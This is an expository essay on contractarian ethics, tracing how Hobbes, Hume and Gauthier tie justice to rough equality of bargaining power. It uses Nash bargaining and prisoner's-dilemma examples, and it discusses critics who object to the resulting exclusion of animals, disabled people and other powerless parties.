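# Contractarian morality and the exclusion of parties without bargaining power

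## What is contractarian morality, and who has a place in it?

Contractarianism is the view that moral rules are the rules self-interested agents would agree to because each of them gains. The idea descends from the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes (1588–1679), and David Gauthier gave it its most influential modern form in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). Contractarians start from what people want and what they can do for and to one another, rather than from God's commands or an ideal of what human beings should become. They try to show that everyone who lives under rules against killing, theft and fraud gains more than they give up.

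Contractarians most want to convince the egoist, who asks why he should be moral when he would lose something by it. So they assume as little kindness as possible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism*, Gauthier gives the parties "non-tuistic" preferences, meaning that no party takes an interest in how the others fare. This assumption doesn't have to be true of real people. Contractarians reason that if the rules benefit even agents who do not care about one another, they should also benefit people who do. But this does not necessarily follow, and Donald Hubin objected in 1991 that actual people, who do care about others, may refuse to keep a bargain that suits only agents who do not.

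Jan Narveson, another contractarian, gave two reasons for accepting moral rules: other people can prey on us, and we can all gain by cooperating with them. Neither reason applies to someone who cannot prey on anybody and has nothing to offer. The parties to the contract must be able to add to what society produces, or at least to threaten its stability, which seems to exclude animals, many severely disabled people and perhaps the global poor. Critics such as Eva Kittay and Martha Nussbaum find this exclusion unacceptable.

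### Hobbes on equality and peace

Hobbes starts in *Leviathan* (1651) from the claim that, although people differ in strength and wit, "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", either by a secret plot or by joining with others who face the same danger. Because people are roughly equal in ability, they are roughly equal in their hope of getting what they want, and two people who want the same thing and cannot share it become enemies. Each has reason to distrust the other, and the safest course for both is to strike first.

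Hobbes argues that without a common power to frighten everyone into good behaviour, people are in a war of every man against every man. By war he means a lasting tendency to fight, even when nobody is fighting. In the chapter *Of the Natural Condition of Mankind, as Concerning Their Felicity, and Misery*, he compares it to bad weather, which is more a tendency to rain over many days than a shower or two. While war lasts, nobody farms, builds or trades, since nobody can count on keeping the proceeds. Nothing is unjust either, because people have not yet agreed on any law.

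Hobbes's way out of the state of war is a set of rules he calls laws of nature, by which he means rules of reason that forbid a person to do what would destroy his own life. The first is to seek peace where there is hope of getting it, and otherwise to use every advantage of war. The second is to give up one's natural right to everything if others do so too, and to keep only as much liberty against them as one would allow them against oneself. Hobbes thinks people give up this right only to gain something for themselves, because every voluntary act aims at some good to the person who does it.

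The ninth law, in the chapter *Of Other Lawes of Nature*, matters most for who has a place in contractarian morality. It requires everyone to acknowledge others as equals. Hobbes argues that people should acknowledge equality if nature made them equal, and should still acknowledge it if nature did not, because people who think themselves equal will make peace only on equal terms. Equal status therefore rests on what others would refuse to accept and the trouble their refusal would cause, rather than on equal worth.

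### The Foole

Hobbes's third law of nature is that people keep their covenants, or agreements. He has a character called the Foole object by asking why anyone should keep an agreement when they would gain by breaking it. The Foole admits that people call such a breach unjust, but argues that it can be reasonable, especially when the gain is so large that the person who breaks the agreement need no longer fear anyone.

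Hobbes limits his answer to promises where the other party has already done its share or some power can compel performance. He does not count a promise as binding when neither side has any security that the other will perform. He argues, first, that an act that could be expected to ruin a person does not become reasonable because he happens to benefit from it. Second, nobody in a dangerous world can survive without allies, and someone who openly thinks it reasonable to cheat his allies can join a society, or stay in one, only through other people's mistakes. It is foolish to stake one's life on other people making such mistakes.

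The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) sets out game theorists' numerical reconstruction of this reply. Two people exchange promises. If both keep faith, they get 2 each, and if both cheat, they get 1 each. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 3 and the victim gets 0. In a single round, cheating always yields more, whatever the other person does. Suppose instead that the rounds continue indefinitely and everyone follows a rule from the economist Robert Sugden: keep faith with the innocent, and cheat those who have cheated an innocent partner. A cheat then gains 1 today and loses 1 in every later round. If p is the chance of another round, lasting honesty is worth 2/(1 − p), while one betrayal followed by permanent distrust is worth 3 + p/(1 − p). Honesty is worth more whenever p is greater than one half.

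The calculation makes the generous assumptions that people know who has cheated, which gets harder as a community grows, and that they punish the cheats. Repeated play also allows many other stable patterns, some with little cooperation. Still, the reply is a strong argument against an ordinary person breaking an everyday promise.

Hobbes's reply to the Foole has much less force in the case the Foole cared about most, that of a man who would seize a kingdom and then fear nobody. Hobbes answers only that the man cannot reasonably expect to succeed, and that his success would teach others to do the same to him. Both answers depend on the usurper remaining vulnerable. In *De Cive* (1642), Hobbes writes that if one man had been so powerful that all the others together could not resist him, he would have had no reason to give up the right that nature gave him, and would have kept dominion over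 everyone else. The weak must obey an irresistible power because they cannot resist it, and no agreement binds that power in return. Hobbes repeats the thought in *Leviathan*, in the chapter *Of the Kingdome of God by Nature*, where he explains God's right to rule and to afflict even the innocent, such as Job. He does not think that any human being has such power, but his reasoning would apply to anyone who did. His case for peace on equal terms therefore depends on his premise that people are roughly equal in power.

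### Contractarianism and contractualism

Contractarianism is easily confused with contractualism, the view, associated with John Rawls and T. M. Scanlon, that moral rules are those justifiable to each person under fair or reasonable conditions. For Scanlon, an act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would disallow it. Rawls has the parties choose principles of justice from behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides their own talents and position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* distinguishes the two theories by why people want to justify themselves to others. A contractarian wants to get others to do what serves his interests, while a contractualist values justification for its own sake because he already regards others as his moral equals. The contractarian therefore has no strategic reason to justify himself to someone who can neither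 help nor harm him, but the contractualist still owes that person a justification. Contractarians reply that contractualists assume what a theory of morality should explain. If the parties need moral norms before they can agree, it is hard to see what the agreement contributes.

### What the parties bargain over

Contractarians often treat the choice of moral rules as a bargain, so three terms from bargaining theory make their disputes easier to follow. The no-interaction baseline is what each party would have if the others were absent. The disagreement point is what each party gets if they reach no agreement, including the effects of what the others can do to that party. The cooperative surplus is what the parties produce together beyond what they would have without an agreement.

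The baseline and the disagreement point are easy to confuse because they coincide in the simplest models. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, assumed that neither person could affect the other's welfare without the other's consent, so failing to agree only meant going without the gains from a deal. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended the treatment to cases involving threats, where failed talks can leave a person worse off than if he had never met the other side. For example, two people who end up fighting over a bottle of wine are worse off than if they had stayed at home.

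The mathematician John Nash also proposed a rule for dividing the gains. If u1 and u2 are what the parties get, and d1 and d2 are what they would get at the disagreement point, rational bargainers will settle on the available outcome that maximises

(u1 − d1)(u2 − d2).

Nash derived this rule from three conditions on a solution. No other available bargain may be better for both people, two people in perfectly symmetrical positions must gain equally, and removing options they would not have chosen must not change the result. He then proved that, given that the units of utility are arbitrary, only the product rule meets all three. The symmetry condition reflects his assumption that the two people are equally skilled at bargaining.

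Working alone, one farmer grows 4 sacks of grain and another grows 2. Together they grow 10, so the surplus is 10 − 4 − 2 = 4. If each farmer values every sack equally, the Nash product is largest when each gains 2. They end with 6 and 4, for a product of 2 × 2 = 4. An equal split of 5 and 5 would give only 1 × 3 = 3. In general, the first farmer gets (10 + d1 − d2)/2, where d1 and d2 are the first and second farmers' fallbacks, the amounts they would grow alone. Lowering his partner's fallback by one sack therefore helps him as much as raising his own by one.

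Threats can change the division. Suppose the first farmer can trample the second's field, without any loss to himself, if the talks fail. The no-interaction baseline is still 4 and 2, but the disagreement point is now 4 and 0. The Nash solution moves to 7 and 3, so the first farmer gains a sack from the threat alone. If each could do the other equal damage, the threats would cancel out and the division would return to 6 and 4.

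If a neighbour who contributes nothing and threatens nothing joins the two farmers, the harvest is still 10. The farmers keep their 6 and 4, and he gets no share.

This result follows from Nash's formula only because the farmers do not need the neighbour's agreement. If talks with him fail, they still have the 6 and 4 that they can secure between themselves, and a three-way deal adds nothing to that. The formula also has a version for any number of bargainers, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Game Theory and Ethics*. If the farmers could not agree on anything without the neighbour, and he would otherwise have nothing, the three of them would split the surplus of 4 equally and he would get one and a third sacks.

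His position changes if he has a box of matches and can burn 3 of the 10 sacks. Without a deal, the farmers have 7 sacks, so the surplus from a deal is 3. If they deal with him as a single party, he gets half of that surplus, a sack and a half, for leaving the barn alone. He now has bargaining power, which is a party's ability to improve its terms by withholding something the others want or by imposing costs on them. Hobbes's equality premise in effect assumes that everyone can impose such costs.

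### Left out, or let in on bad terms

The second farmer, with 3 sacks instead of 4, and the neighbour, with none, both have something to complain about. But their complaints differ, so answering one may not answer the other.

Stark (2009), in *Contractarianism and cooperation*, gives an example of bad terms in which Mary and Marty will receive $100 if they can agree on how to divide it, and nothing otherwise. Mary hardly cares whether she gets a share, while Marty is desperate for money. She will accept nothing less than $75, so he takes $25. His need weakens his bargaining position even though nobody has threatened to hurt him. Nash's rule, which maximizes the product of the two parties' gains in utility, gives the same split if Mary values every dollar equally and Marty's utility rises with the cube root of his dollars. Rawls refused to call such an arrangement just. In his view, "to each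 according to his threat advantage" is not a conception of justice, because it lets the capacity to intimidate or hold out decide what people deserve.

Marty, though, is a party to the agreement. Mary needs his consent, he gains from the deal, and he can hold her to it. None of this is true of the people Stark describes as standing "outside of justice". Like the powerless creatures David Hume imagined living among human beings, they have nothing that would make it rational for others to deal with them. Others may not leave them in peace, either. If the farmers' neighbour keeps a hen and cannot defend it, his no-interaction baseline is one hen and his disagreement point may be none. On the bargaining view, the farmers do him no injustice by taking it, because they have no duties of justice to anyone with whom they have no agreement. A ban on threats would bring the second farmer back up to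 4 sacks. If it also covered the neighbour, it might let him keep his hen, but it would not get him any grain.

The neighbour lacks moral standing, which means being owed duties in one's own right. A being without moral standing may still have some protection through an indirect duty, which concerns that being but is owed to someone else, such as its owner. In an example from Hobbes's discussion of injury, a master orders his servant to give money to a stranger, and the servant keeps it. The stranger bears the loss, but the servant has wronged only the master, because he had promised the stranger nothing.

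Dogs are often in the stranger's position. If Jane promises Bob not to kick his dog Rosko, her duty concerns Rosko but she owes it to Bob, who can release her from it whenever he likes. Some contractarians think Bob could refuse to deal with Jane unless she recognised duties to Rosko himself, in which case kicking Rosko would wrong both the dog and Bob. Even then, Rosko's standing would depend on Bob having bargaining power and choosing to use it for him.

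## Why did Hume tie justice to rough equality of power?

Rosko the dog had only as much protection as Bob was willing to bargain for. The Scottish philosopher David Hume (1711–1776) thought that people owe the powerless kind treatment even if nobody bargains for them, but that they don't owe them justice. Philosophers still argue over his reasons.

Hume was only partly a contractarian, because he thought that rules of property develop without any contract, as people notice that they benefit from restraint when others show it too. Two men rowing a boat similarly fall into a common stroke without exchanging promises. But he agreed with Hobbes that people first adopt such rules because they gain from them, and he examined in some detail what follows when they would gain nothing.

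### Changing the conditions of life

In *Of Justice*, the third section of *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume tries to show that justice comes entirely from its usefulness to the public. By justice he mostly means respect for property. He imagines changing one condition of human life at a time and asks whether rules of property would still do any good.

Suppose nature gave everyone everything they wanted, without work. Nobody would bother to divide things up, because anyone who lost something could take another just as good. People already treat air this way, and Hume adds that where water is scarce and land plentiful, they may own the water and leave the land in common. Or suppose that goods stay scarce but everybody cares as much about others as about himself. Fences and promises would then be pointless. Families come close to this, and Hume mentions religious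 enthusiasts who held their goods in common until selfishness returned and they had to go back to private property.

Hume then turns to the opposite extremes. After a shipwreck, people may grab whatever keeps them afloat, whoever owns it. A decent man who falls among ruffians may take any sword he finds, since respecting their property would protect neither him nor anyone else. Ordinary life lies between these extremes. Goods are scarce, but work can produce more of them, and people are partial to themselves but can learn the advantages of fairness. Hume concludes that the rules of justice are useful and binding only under these conditions.

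These cases support Hume's view of property well, but his view of justice in general less well. He asks whether starving people with no government would commit a crime if they divided the bread equally by force, and he expects the answer no. But people may naturally give that answer because they think equal shares are fair when everyone is starving. If so, the famine suspends property but not justice. Beating people or locking them up would also still harm them in a world of plenty, so justice would still matter there.

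### Creatures that cannot make their resentment felt

Hume next imagines a species that lives among human beings and can reason, but is so weak in body and mind that it is "incapable of all resistance". However badly people provoked these creatures, they could never make people "feel the effects of their resentment". Hume thinks the "laws of humanity" would require people to give them "gentle usage". But people would be under no restraint of justice towards them, and the creatures could own nothing and would have to hand over whatever people coveted. Hume does not call this arrangement a society, because a society "supposes a degree of equality".

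Baier (1980), in *Hume on Resentment*, points out that this condition is new. Hume's earlier *Treatise of Human Nature* listed only moderate scarcity and moderate selfishness. Baier also notices how social the creatures seem. They understand commands, hold possessions, give them up when told to and resent their position. So Hume excludes them only because they cannot retaliate, not because they lack reason or have nothing that people want.

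Hume holds that people with overwhelming power over others do wrong if they are cruel to them, but do no injustice, whatever they take. Hobbes goes further, holding that a being with irresistible power has no reason to give up its right to anything.

Hume does not make clear how weak a being must be to fall outside justice. "A degree of equality" suggests that a being needs considerable power to be included, while "incapable of all resistance" suggests that even a little is enough. On the second phrase, the farmers would owe justice to the neighbour with the box of matches, although he is much weaker than they are. Zagorac (2015), in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, follows Arthur Kuflik in thinking that Hume must mean effective resistance, since animals obviously struggle and try to avoid pain. A bull can gore a farmer, but it can't make farmers change how they treat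 cattle. On this reading, justice covers a being only if its resistance causes the strong so much trouble that rules are worth having.

Rules of property would help nobody in a world of plenty, but they would greatly help creatures too weak to resist their masters. Hume still calls the rules "totally useless" in the creatures' case because "no inconvenience ever results" from the masters' power. He can only mean inconvenience to the masters. Yet his stated test is usefulness to the public, so he must have excluded the creatures from the public before applying it, and whether they belong there is the point in dispute.

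Brian Barry and Martha Nussbaum explain this by reading Hume as holding that justice is a scheme for mutual advantage, so the strong have no reason to extend it to beings from whom they gain nothing. Hope (2010), in *The Circumstances of Justice*, denies that Hume builds mutual advantage into the conditions of justice. Limongi (2025), in *Assimetrias de poder e fronteiras da justiça na filosofia de Hume*, also thinks that Barry and Nussbaum's account is incomplete. On Limongi's reading, self-interest leads people to set up the rules, but they value the rules afterwards because they care about society. This is fairer to Hume's moral theory as a whole, but it makes the passage on the weak creatures harder to defend. Mutual advantage would give Hume a reason to exclude the creatures, but if people approve of justice because they sympathise with those it helps, and they can sympathise with the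 creatures, it is hard to see why they should not approve of extending justice to them.

### Animals, Native Americans and women

Hume says that humans are "plainly" in this position toward animals. His other two examples are less straightforward. The "great superiority" of Europeans over Native Americans "tempted us to imagine ourselves on the same footing" toward them as toward animals, and Europeans threw off all restraints of justice and even of humanity. In many nations, men also reduce women to something like slavery and bar them from owning property. Men are strong enough to maintain this "severe tyranny" as long as they stand together, but women, by their "insinuation, address, and charms", can usually "break the confederacy" and share in the rights of society.

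The confederacy of men against women is strong only while its members hold together, which is difficult because most of them live with women and want their affection. A weaker group can therefore gain rights without equal force if it can win over individual members of the stronger group. Rights that rest on this are fragile. *The Humean Female* (1976) criticizes Hume for admitting women to the privileges of society only out of humanity and on the strength of their charms, while still supposing that men generally deserve to own and run the household.

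Baier thinks the case of women led Hume to add the condition about power. In the *Treatise*, Hume had defended special duties of chastity for women on the ground that fathers will support only children they believe to be their own. That raised the question of whether women could be parties to conventions that burdened them so much more than they burdened men.

Hume's choice of words suggests that he disapproves of two of these exclusions, even as he explains them. "Tyranny" implies condemnation, and people who are "tempted to imagine" something are usually mistaken. Baier charitably reads Hume as predicting that nobody can count on the strong to make rules that protect the weak, though they sometimes do. Children, for example, have rights under laws that adults made. Limongi treats the three examples as points on a scale, from animals, who are least able to make their resentment felt, to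 women, who are most able, and thinks Hume's real subject is how the boundaries of justice move. Hume goes on to describe how rules begin within a family, spread to a society of several families, and then reach other societies as people come to deal with them.

The charitable reading has limits. Hume says that people would not, "properly speaking, lie under any restraint of justice", which is a claim about what they owe the creatures and not just a prediction that they will ignore the creatures' claims. His account of how justice spreads doesn't help the powerless much either, since he says that societies extend it as they deal with one another for "mutual convenience and advantage". Limongi puts more weight on sympathy, and argues that nobody can live among feeling creatures without feeling their resentment to some degree. But Hume more likely uses the "effects" of resentment to mean what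 an angry being can do to people.

So Hume can criticise the Europeans for overestimating their superiority and for being inhumane. But neither fault would make it unjust to take the land of a people who really were powerless.

Philosophers disagree about whether any human beings could be in that position. Hope argues that Hume wrote of a "species" because he did not think the gap between human beings could be that large. Barry had argued two decades earlier that the whole human species would fit Hume's description if it met another with far more advanced technology.

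### Whether humanity protects enough

Hume's defenders answer that he leaves the weak creatures outside justice but not outside morality, since humanity still applies to them. Hume uses "humanity" to mean a disinterested preference for other people's happiness over their misery, and he thinks almost everyone has it. If it reliably stopped the strong from hurting the weak, it might not matter much that this protection isn't called justice.

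Zagorac doubts that humanity, as Hume describes it, is reliable, because people can feel for strangers, for characters in a play and for animals, but they mostly help those close to them. Hume thought this was for the best, since affection spread over everyone would be too thin to do any good. Zagorac adds that the feeling doesn't guarantee help even for those close to us. In the *Treatise*, Hume says that people do little for others from disinterested motives, because they are "naturally very limited" in their kindness. He does make some kindness a duty, such as a father's care for his children or a rich man's gifts to the poor. Kindness beyond these duties is admirable, but a person who doesn't show it need not be vicious.

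She also objects that gentle treatment leaves the imbalance of power unchanged. A kind master still rules the creatures, and Hume's account doesn't specify which of their interests he must consider when they conflict with his own. In the earlier example, humanity might move the two farmers to let their neighbour keep his hen, and perhaps to give him some grain in a bad winter. But he would have no claim to either, even if they had been generous the year before.

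Some of these doubts apply to justice too, since the strong also break its rules when they can get away with it. But people subject to those rules can point to a definite rule when they complain, and other members of the society have an interest in taking their side. If contractarians assume, as Gauthier does, that the parties take no interest in one another, they also can't follow Hume in relying on humanity to protect those whom justice excludes.

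Ridge (2011), in *Hume, The Circumstances of Justice, and Paternalism*, raises a different objection. He argues that even if humanity were strong and reliable, Hume's best reply to his critics would commit him to an "odious form of paternalism". Zagorac recounts Ridge's example of a spaceship crew who find a planet of rational beings with less advanced technology. An ecological disaster will soon destroy the planet. The crew can move the inhabitants to another where they would live equally well, but the inhabitants understand the danger and refuse to go. The crew move them by force, acting from humanity and believing they are doing good. Humanity gives the inhabitants no right to refuse, because it is a concern for people's good rather than for letting them decide.

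Pollock (2016) replies that Hume's creatures differ from the people on Ridge's planet. He thinks Hume leaves the creatures outside justice because they cannot feel the "pain of dependence", the unease of being wholly at the mercy of someone stronger. Beings who could feel it would have reason to resent their exclusion, but Hume's creatures would not think that paternalistic treatment wronged them, because they cannot feel it. Pollock concludes that such treatment of them is not objectionable.

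This reply has two weaknesses. Hume describes the creatures as having resentment they cannot act on, and Baier takes them to resent their inferior status in particular. Pollock would have to say that they resent injuries but not dependence, a distinction Hume does not make in the passage. The reply also changes the test. If a being's reason to resent exclusion is the pain of dependence, then proud but helpless people have as good a complaint as powerful ones. That theory would be more attractive, but it doesn't fit Hume's stated reason, that the masters suffer no inconvenience.

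### Reid on resentment

Thomas Reid, a Scottish contemporary of Hume, thought that resentment already contains the idea of justice. If he was right, the resentment of Hume's weak creatures matters even when nobody has to fear it.

Powell and Yaffe reconstruct Reid's argument against Hume in *Reid on Favors, Injuries, and the Natural Virtue of Justice*. Hume accepts that gratitude and resentment are natural feelings, which people would have without any conventions. But an adult feels grateful for a favour, which gives him more than he was owed, and resents an injury, which deprives him of something he was owed. He must therefore have some idea of what people owe him. If the feelings are natural, that idea is natural too, and justice can exist without a convention.

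Powell and Yaffe give the example of a man who makes a birdhouse from a piece of wood that nobody owns. The wind carries the birdhouse off and a neighbour brings it back. A small child would be grateful to get it back. Reid thinks the man might thank the neighbour for his trouble, but would not feel grateful for the birdhouse itself, because it was already his.

Hume could resist Reid's argument. People might react differently to losing things they have made than to other losses without any idea that others owe them those things, just as a plant grows towards the sun without any idea of where the sun is. Or, if moral judgments are feelings rather than beliefs, someone might resent an injury without having a concept of justice. Powell and Yaffe conclude that Reid's argument succeeds only on a view of the mind that Hume rejected.

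Even if Reid's argument succeeds, it covers only some of the weak. A rational creature whose master takes its food would see itself as wronged, even if it were too weak to do anything about it. But Reid thought that small children resent any hurt, deserved or not, and learn to distinguish injuries from other hurts only as they learn to reason. His argument therefore does little for animals that never learn to reason.

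Reid also noticed that Hume's account of justice is almost entirely about property. Limongi uses this point in animals' favor, suggesting that Hume excludes them from property without necessarily denying them protection against suffering, and that people could add this protection to the rules later. That is possible, but people would have to choose to do it. Hume also says the creatures could have no "right or property" against their masters, which seems to cover more than land and goods.

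### Rawls's restatement and Estlund's challenge

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls called Hume's conditions the "circumstances of justice". He describes them as the normal conditions under which human cooperation is "both possible and necessary". Some concern the world, where resources are moderately scarce and people's powers are similar enough that no one can dominate the rest. Others concern the people themselves, who have different aims and disagree about religion, philosophy and politics. Rawls thought such disagreement need not come from selfishness, since honest people with limited knowledge will disagree anyway.

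Rawls thus kept the condition about power, although he rejected bargaining from strength. In *Liberal Dependency Care Versus Subject-Centered Liberal Justice*, Wolf objects that a theory that starts from Hume's conditions leaves people who need lifelong care unrepresented when the parties choose the principles, so their claim to care gets a lower priority.

Estlund (2016), in *What Is Circumstantial About Justice?*, questions whether the circumstances of justice limit justice at all. He distinguishes when people need rules of justice, when such rules will emerge, and when it makes sense to call conduct just or unjust. People who have lived under fair rules for long enough might follow them willingly, without the threat of punishment and whatever others do. They would no longer need the rules, but their conduct would still be just. In Estlund's view, justice does require that something puts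 people at odds, but this can happen even among people with no moral faults. If several people each have a dying parent and there is only one dose of the cure, they face a question of justice although none of them is greedy.

Estlund then asks who is supposed to need the rules, since some people may win most of the fights and be better off without them. If rules emerge only when everyone gains, including the powerful, that would explain which rules people adopt, but it would not follow that only those rules can be just. Estlund also says he believes that an arrangement's failure to benefit everyone has no bearing on whether justice requires it, but he does not argue for this.

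Estlund does not discuss the weak creatures, but his distinction applies directly to them. Hume plausibly explains why their masters would never adopt rules to protect them. To show that the masters do not treat the creatures unjustly, he must also assume that there is no justice apart from the rules people have reason to adopt. Hume believed something close to that. Estlund argues that people need an independent standard to tell which of the many possible sets of rules would be just, and that this standard cannot be a human invention.

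Hope defends a more modest role for the circumstances of justice. He thinks moral reasoning has to guide action in the world as it is, so no plausible theory can ignore certain features of that world. This is a good reason for a theory of justice to take account of inequalities of power, but not yet a reason to think that the strong owe no justice to those who cannot resist them.

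## How does Gauthier derive morality from bargaining?

David Gauthier openly accepts Hume's assumption that there is no justice apart from the rules people have reason to adopt. He treats moral theory as a branch of rational choice theory, which studies how agents should act to get what they most prefer. In *Morals by Agreement* he argues that agents who care nothing for one another would still agree on moral rules and keep them.

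In 1967, Gauthier wrote that anyone who needs a non-moral reason for being moral cannot have one. He took this back in *The Incompleat Egoist* (Gauthier, 1983), lectures he gave while finishing *Morals by Agreement*. He also recalled there that he first saw the problem clearly when the philosopher Howard Sobel took him aside after a talk, probably in 1965, sketched a small table of payoffs and told him that he was talking about the prisoner's dilemma.

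### Where selfishness does no harm

Gauthier begins with a perfectly competitive market, where people don't need morality. No buyer or seller is big enough to affect a price, so each takes prices as given and does as well as possible. Gauthier calls this kind of choice parametric, because the chooser treats the surroundings as fixed and need not consider how others will respond. The result is Pareto-optimal, meaning that nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. A moral rule that limited people's choices could only help some at the expense of others, so Gauthier calls the perfect market a "morally free zone".

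The market Gauthier has in mind already presupposes some morality, because people can trade only if they own things and mostly refrain from force and fraud. It must also be free of externalities, which are effects on people who never agreed to them, such as smoke from a factory.

Even in this ideal market, a person's income equals what their labour and property add to production, so people with nothing to sell already have nothing before any bargaining starts. Gauthier sees no partiality in this standard, since it applies equally to everyone.

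Real life has many externalities, and these can leave selfish people worse off than if they had cooperated. Gauthier adapts an example from the political scientist Russell Hardin. Ten people can each pay $5 for a unit of some public good, and every unit is worth $1 to each of the ten, whoever paid for it. If all of them pay, each gets $10 worth of the good for $5. But if n of the others have paid, a person gains n − 4 dollars by paying and n dollars by refusing. Refusing is always $4 better, so ten selfish people buy nothing and gain nothing.

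This is a prisoner's dilemma with ten players instead of the two who exchange promises in the game theorists' version of Hobbes's Foole. In both cases, each person does best by not cooperating, whatever the others do, yet all of them would do better if everyone cooperated. Gauthier thinks morality serves here as a restraint that leaves each person better off than if nobody were restrained. To make his case, he has to explain how rational agents would share the gains and why they would then keep their agreement.

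### Dividing the gains

Gauthier's bargain is imaginary. In the lectures, an ideally rational version of each person negotiates, so nobody gains from being a skilled haggler. The parties also choose their principles before society exists, so nobody can exploit a privilege society gave them. But unlike Rawls's parties, they know their own natural abilities, because Gauthier thinks the bargain must be rational for each person as he actually is. Someone born with few abilities therefore has little to offer in the bargain.

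Each party first claims as much as he can without leaving the others worse off than at their starting points. The claims are incompatible, so the parties have to give way, and Gauthier measures how far each does so:

relative concession = (maximum claim − outcome) / (maximum claim − starting point).

A party's relative concession is 0 if he gets everything he claimed and 1 if he gains nothing from cooperating. Under Gauthier's principle of minimax relative concession, the parties choose the outcome that makes the largest relative concession as small as possible.

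The two farmers grow 4 and 2 sacks alone and 10 together, so the first can claim up to 8 sacks and the second up to 6. If they end with 6 and 4, the first farmer's concession is (8 − 6)/(8 − 4) = 1/2 and the second's is (6 − 4)/(6 − 2) = 1/2. If they end with 7 and 3, the second farmer's concession rises to 3/4, and he can object that nobody needs to concede so much. More generally, if the surplus is S and one farmer gets x of it, the two concessions are (S − x)/S and x/S. These always add up to 1, so the larger is smallest when both are one half, which means the farmers split the surplus equally.

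The formula does not require comparing one person's happiness with another's, because the arbitrary zero and unit of a utility scale, like those of a temperature scale, cancel out of the fraction.

Nash's rule also gives the farmers 6 and 4, but the two rules can give different results. Nash's rule gave the desperate Marty only $25 of the $100 he was dividing with Mary. With the same utilities, Gauthier's rule gives him about $32, because with that split each of them concedes about 32 per cent of the utility they could have claimed. Marty's need still reduces his share, though by less than under Nash's rule.

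The starting point of the bargain matters as much as the formula. Gauthier does not start from the disagreement point, because his Lockean proviso removes whatever a party would gain from threats. The proviso forbids bettering one's own position through interaction that worsens another's.

The farmers' neighbour, who grows nothing, does no better under this rule than under Nash's. Gauthier limits each person's claim to the part of the surplus that he helps to produce, because the others would leave out anyone who demanded a share of what they could make without him. The neighbour's maximum claim is therefore the same as his starting point, and his relative concession is zero divided by zero. He has no stake in the bargain, so he falls outside the rule rather than receiving an unfairly small share under it.

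### Why keep the bargain?

The Foole could accept all this and still ask why he should keep an agreement when cheating pays. Hobbes answered that a cheat will eventually find himself without allies. Gauthier wants an answer that works even for people who face such a choice only once.

Gauthier compares two kinds of agent. A straightforward maximizer always does whatever will benefit him most. A constrained maximizer keeps fair bargains with people she expects to keep them too, and pursues her own interest with everyone else. If everyone could tell which kind of agent the others were, constrained maximizers would do better because they would cooperate with one another. Straightforward maximizers would still make the most of their opportunities, but those opportunities would be worse because nobody would cooperate with them. They would do better than constrained maximizers if nobody could tell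 the two kinds apart, because they could cheat people who took them for cooperators.

Gauthier thinks that real people are "translucent", so that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing but not with certainty. He gives a payoff of 1 for cheating a cooperator, 2/3 for cooperating together, 1/3 when neither cooperates and 0 for being the victim. Let r be the share of constrained agents in the population. Let p be the chance that two constrained agents who meet will recognise each other and cooperate, and q the chance that a constrained agent who meets a straightforward one will fail to see through him and be exploited. Every other encounter yields 1/3 each. The expected payoffs are then

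constrained: 1/3 + rp/3 − (1 − r)q/3

straightforward: 1/3 + 2rq/3.

The constrained agent gains an extra third when she finds a partner and loses a third when someone exploits her. The straightforward agent gains two thirds whenever he exploits someone. A little algebra shows that constraint pays only if

p/q > (r + 1)/r.

If half the population is constrained, successful recognition must be more than three times as likely as exploitation. With p at 0.8 and q at 0.2, for example, constrained agents have an expected payoff of about 0.43 and straightforward ones 0.40. If only a tenth of the population is constrained, the ratio must exceed 11, and even if nearly everyone is constrained, it must exceed 2.

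So whether honesty is in a person's interest depends on how well people can read one another and how many of them are honest. Gauthier admits that this is an empirical matter, though he expects people who want the benefits of cooperation to get better at recognising cooperators and at showing that they are cooperators themselves. He also says that an egoist would sometimes benefit from only pretending to be constrained, but that nobody has shown this would always be so, since other people may see through the act and keeping it up may be too great a strain. This is a fair reply, but it won't persuade someone who can deceive others easily and without being caught.

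Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, improved Gauthier's calculation by allowing for accidental exploitation, but argued that it still fails if everybody is choosing a disposition rationally. It works only for a single newcomer to a population of people who follow fixed rules. In the example above, where p is four times q, constraint is advantageous only if more than a third of the others are constrained. If the others are making the same calculation, the newcomer cannot treat the share who are constrained as given, and a population of egoists would have no reason to change one by one. Gauthier had criticised Rawls for treating the choice of moral principles as parametric, that is, as if other people's choices were fixed, but his own argument seems to treat the choice of a disposition in the same way.

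Even if a farmer benefits from being the sort of person who keeps his word, he would gain still more by keeping all ten sacks once his partner has helped bring in the harvest. Gauthier holds that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it. But the Foole could agree that honest people do well and still regard each honest act as a mistake.

### Whose cooperation is worth having

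The limits of Gauthier's morality follow from the same calculation. If cooperation with some group yielded only 0.4 instead of 2/3, and half of the population were constrained, recognition would have to be more than fifteen times as likely as exploitation, rather than three times, for constraint to be advantageous. If cooperation yielded no more than the 1/3 that people get without it, constraint would never be advantageous, however well people could recognize one another's dispositions.

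The strong don't face a prisoner's dilemma with the powerless. The farmers neither need nor fear their neighbour, so they lose nothing by not binding themselves. Gauthier accepts that among unequals "one party may benefit most by coercing the other" and that, under his theory, that party has no reason to refrain. Others may condemn the coercion, but they cannot claim that a rationally grounded morality forbids it.

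Later in the book, Gauthier says that animals, the unborn and people born with severe disabilities fall "beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality". He argues that people can rationally defend a disposition to obey moral constraints only as far as they can expect to benefit from it. He is describing the scope of his argument and does not recommend cruelty to anyone. Excluding the unborn fits awkwardly with his attempt, elsewhere in the book, to include future people through the overlap between generations.

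Gauthier observes that medicine increasingly lets a society transfer benefits to people who lower its average level of well-being, and that such people are not party to the moral relationships his theory supports. He does not count the old among them, because they have paid for their care by working earlier in life. The main problem, in his view, is care for disabled people. He thinks that talk of enabling them to live productive lives, when they need more in services than they could ever produce, hides an issue that "understandably, no one wants to face".

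This remark is hard to reconcile with Gauthier's own view that value depends on what people prefer. Many parents would rather have their disabled child than the money and time that his care requires. Measured by those preferences, the child may well add more value than he takes. Gauthier can ignore these preferences only because he assumes that the parties take no interest in one another.

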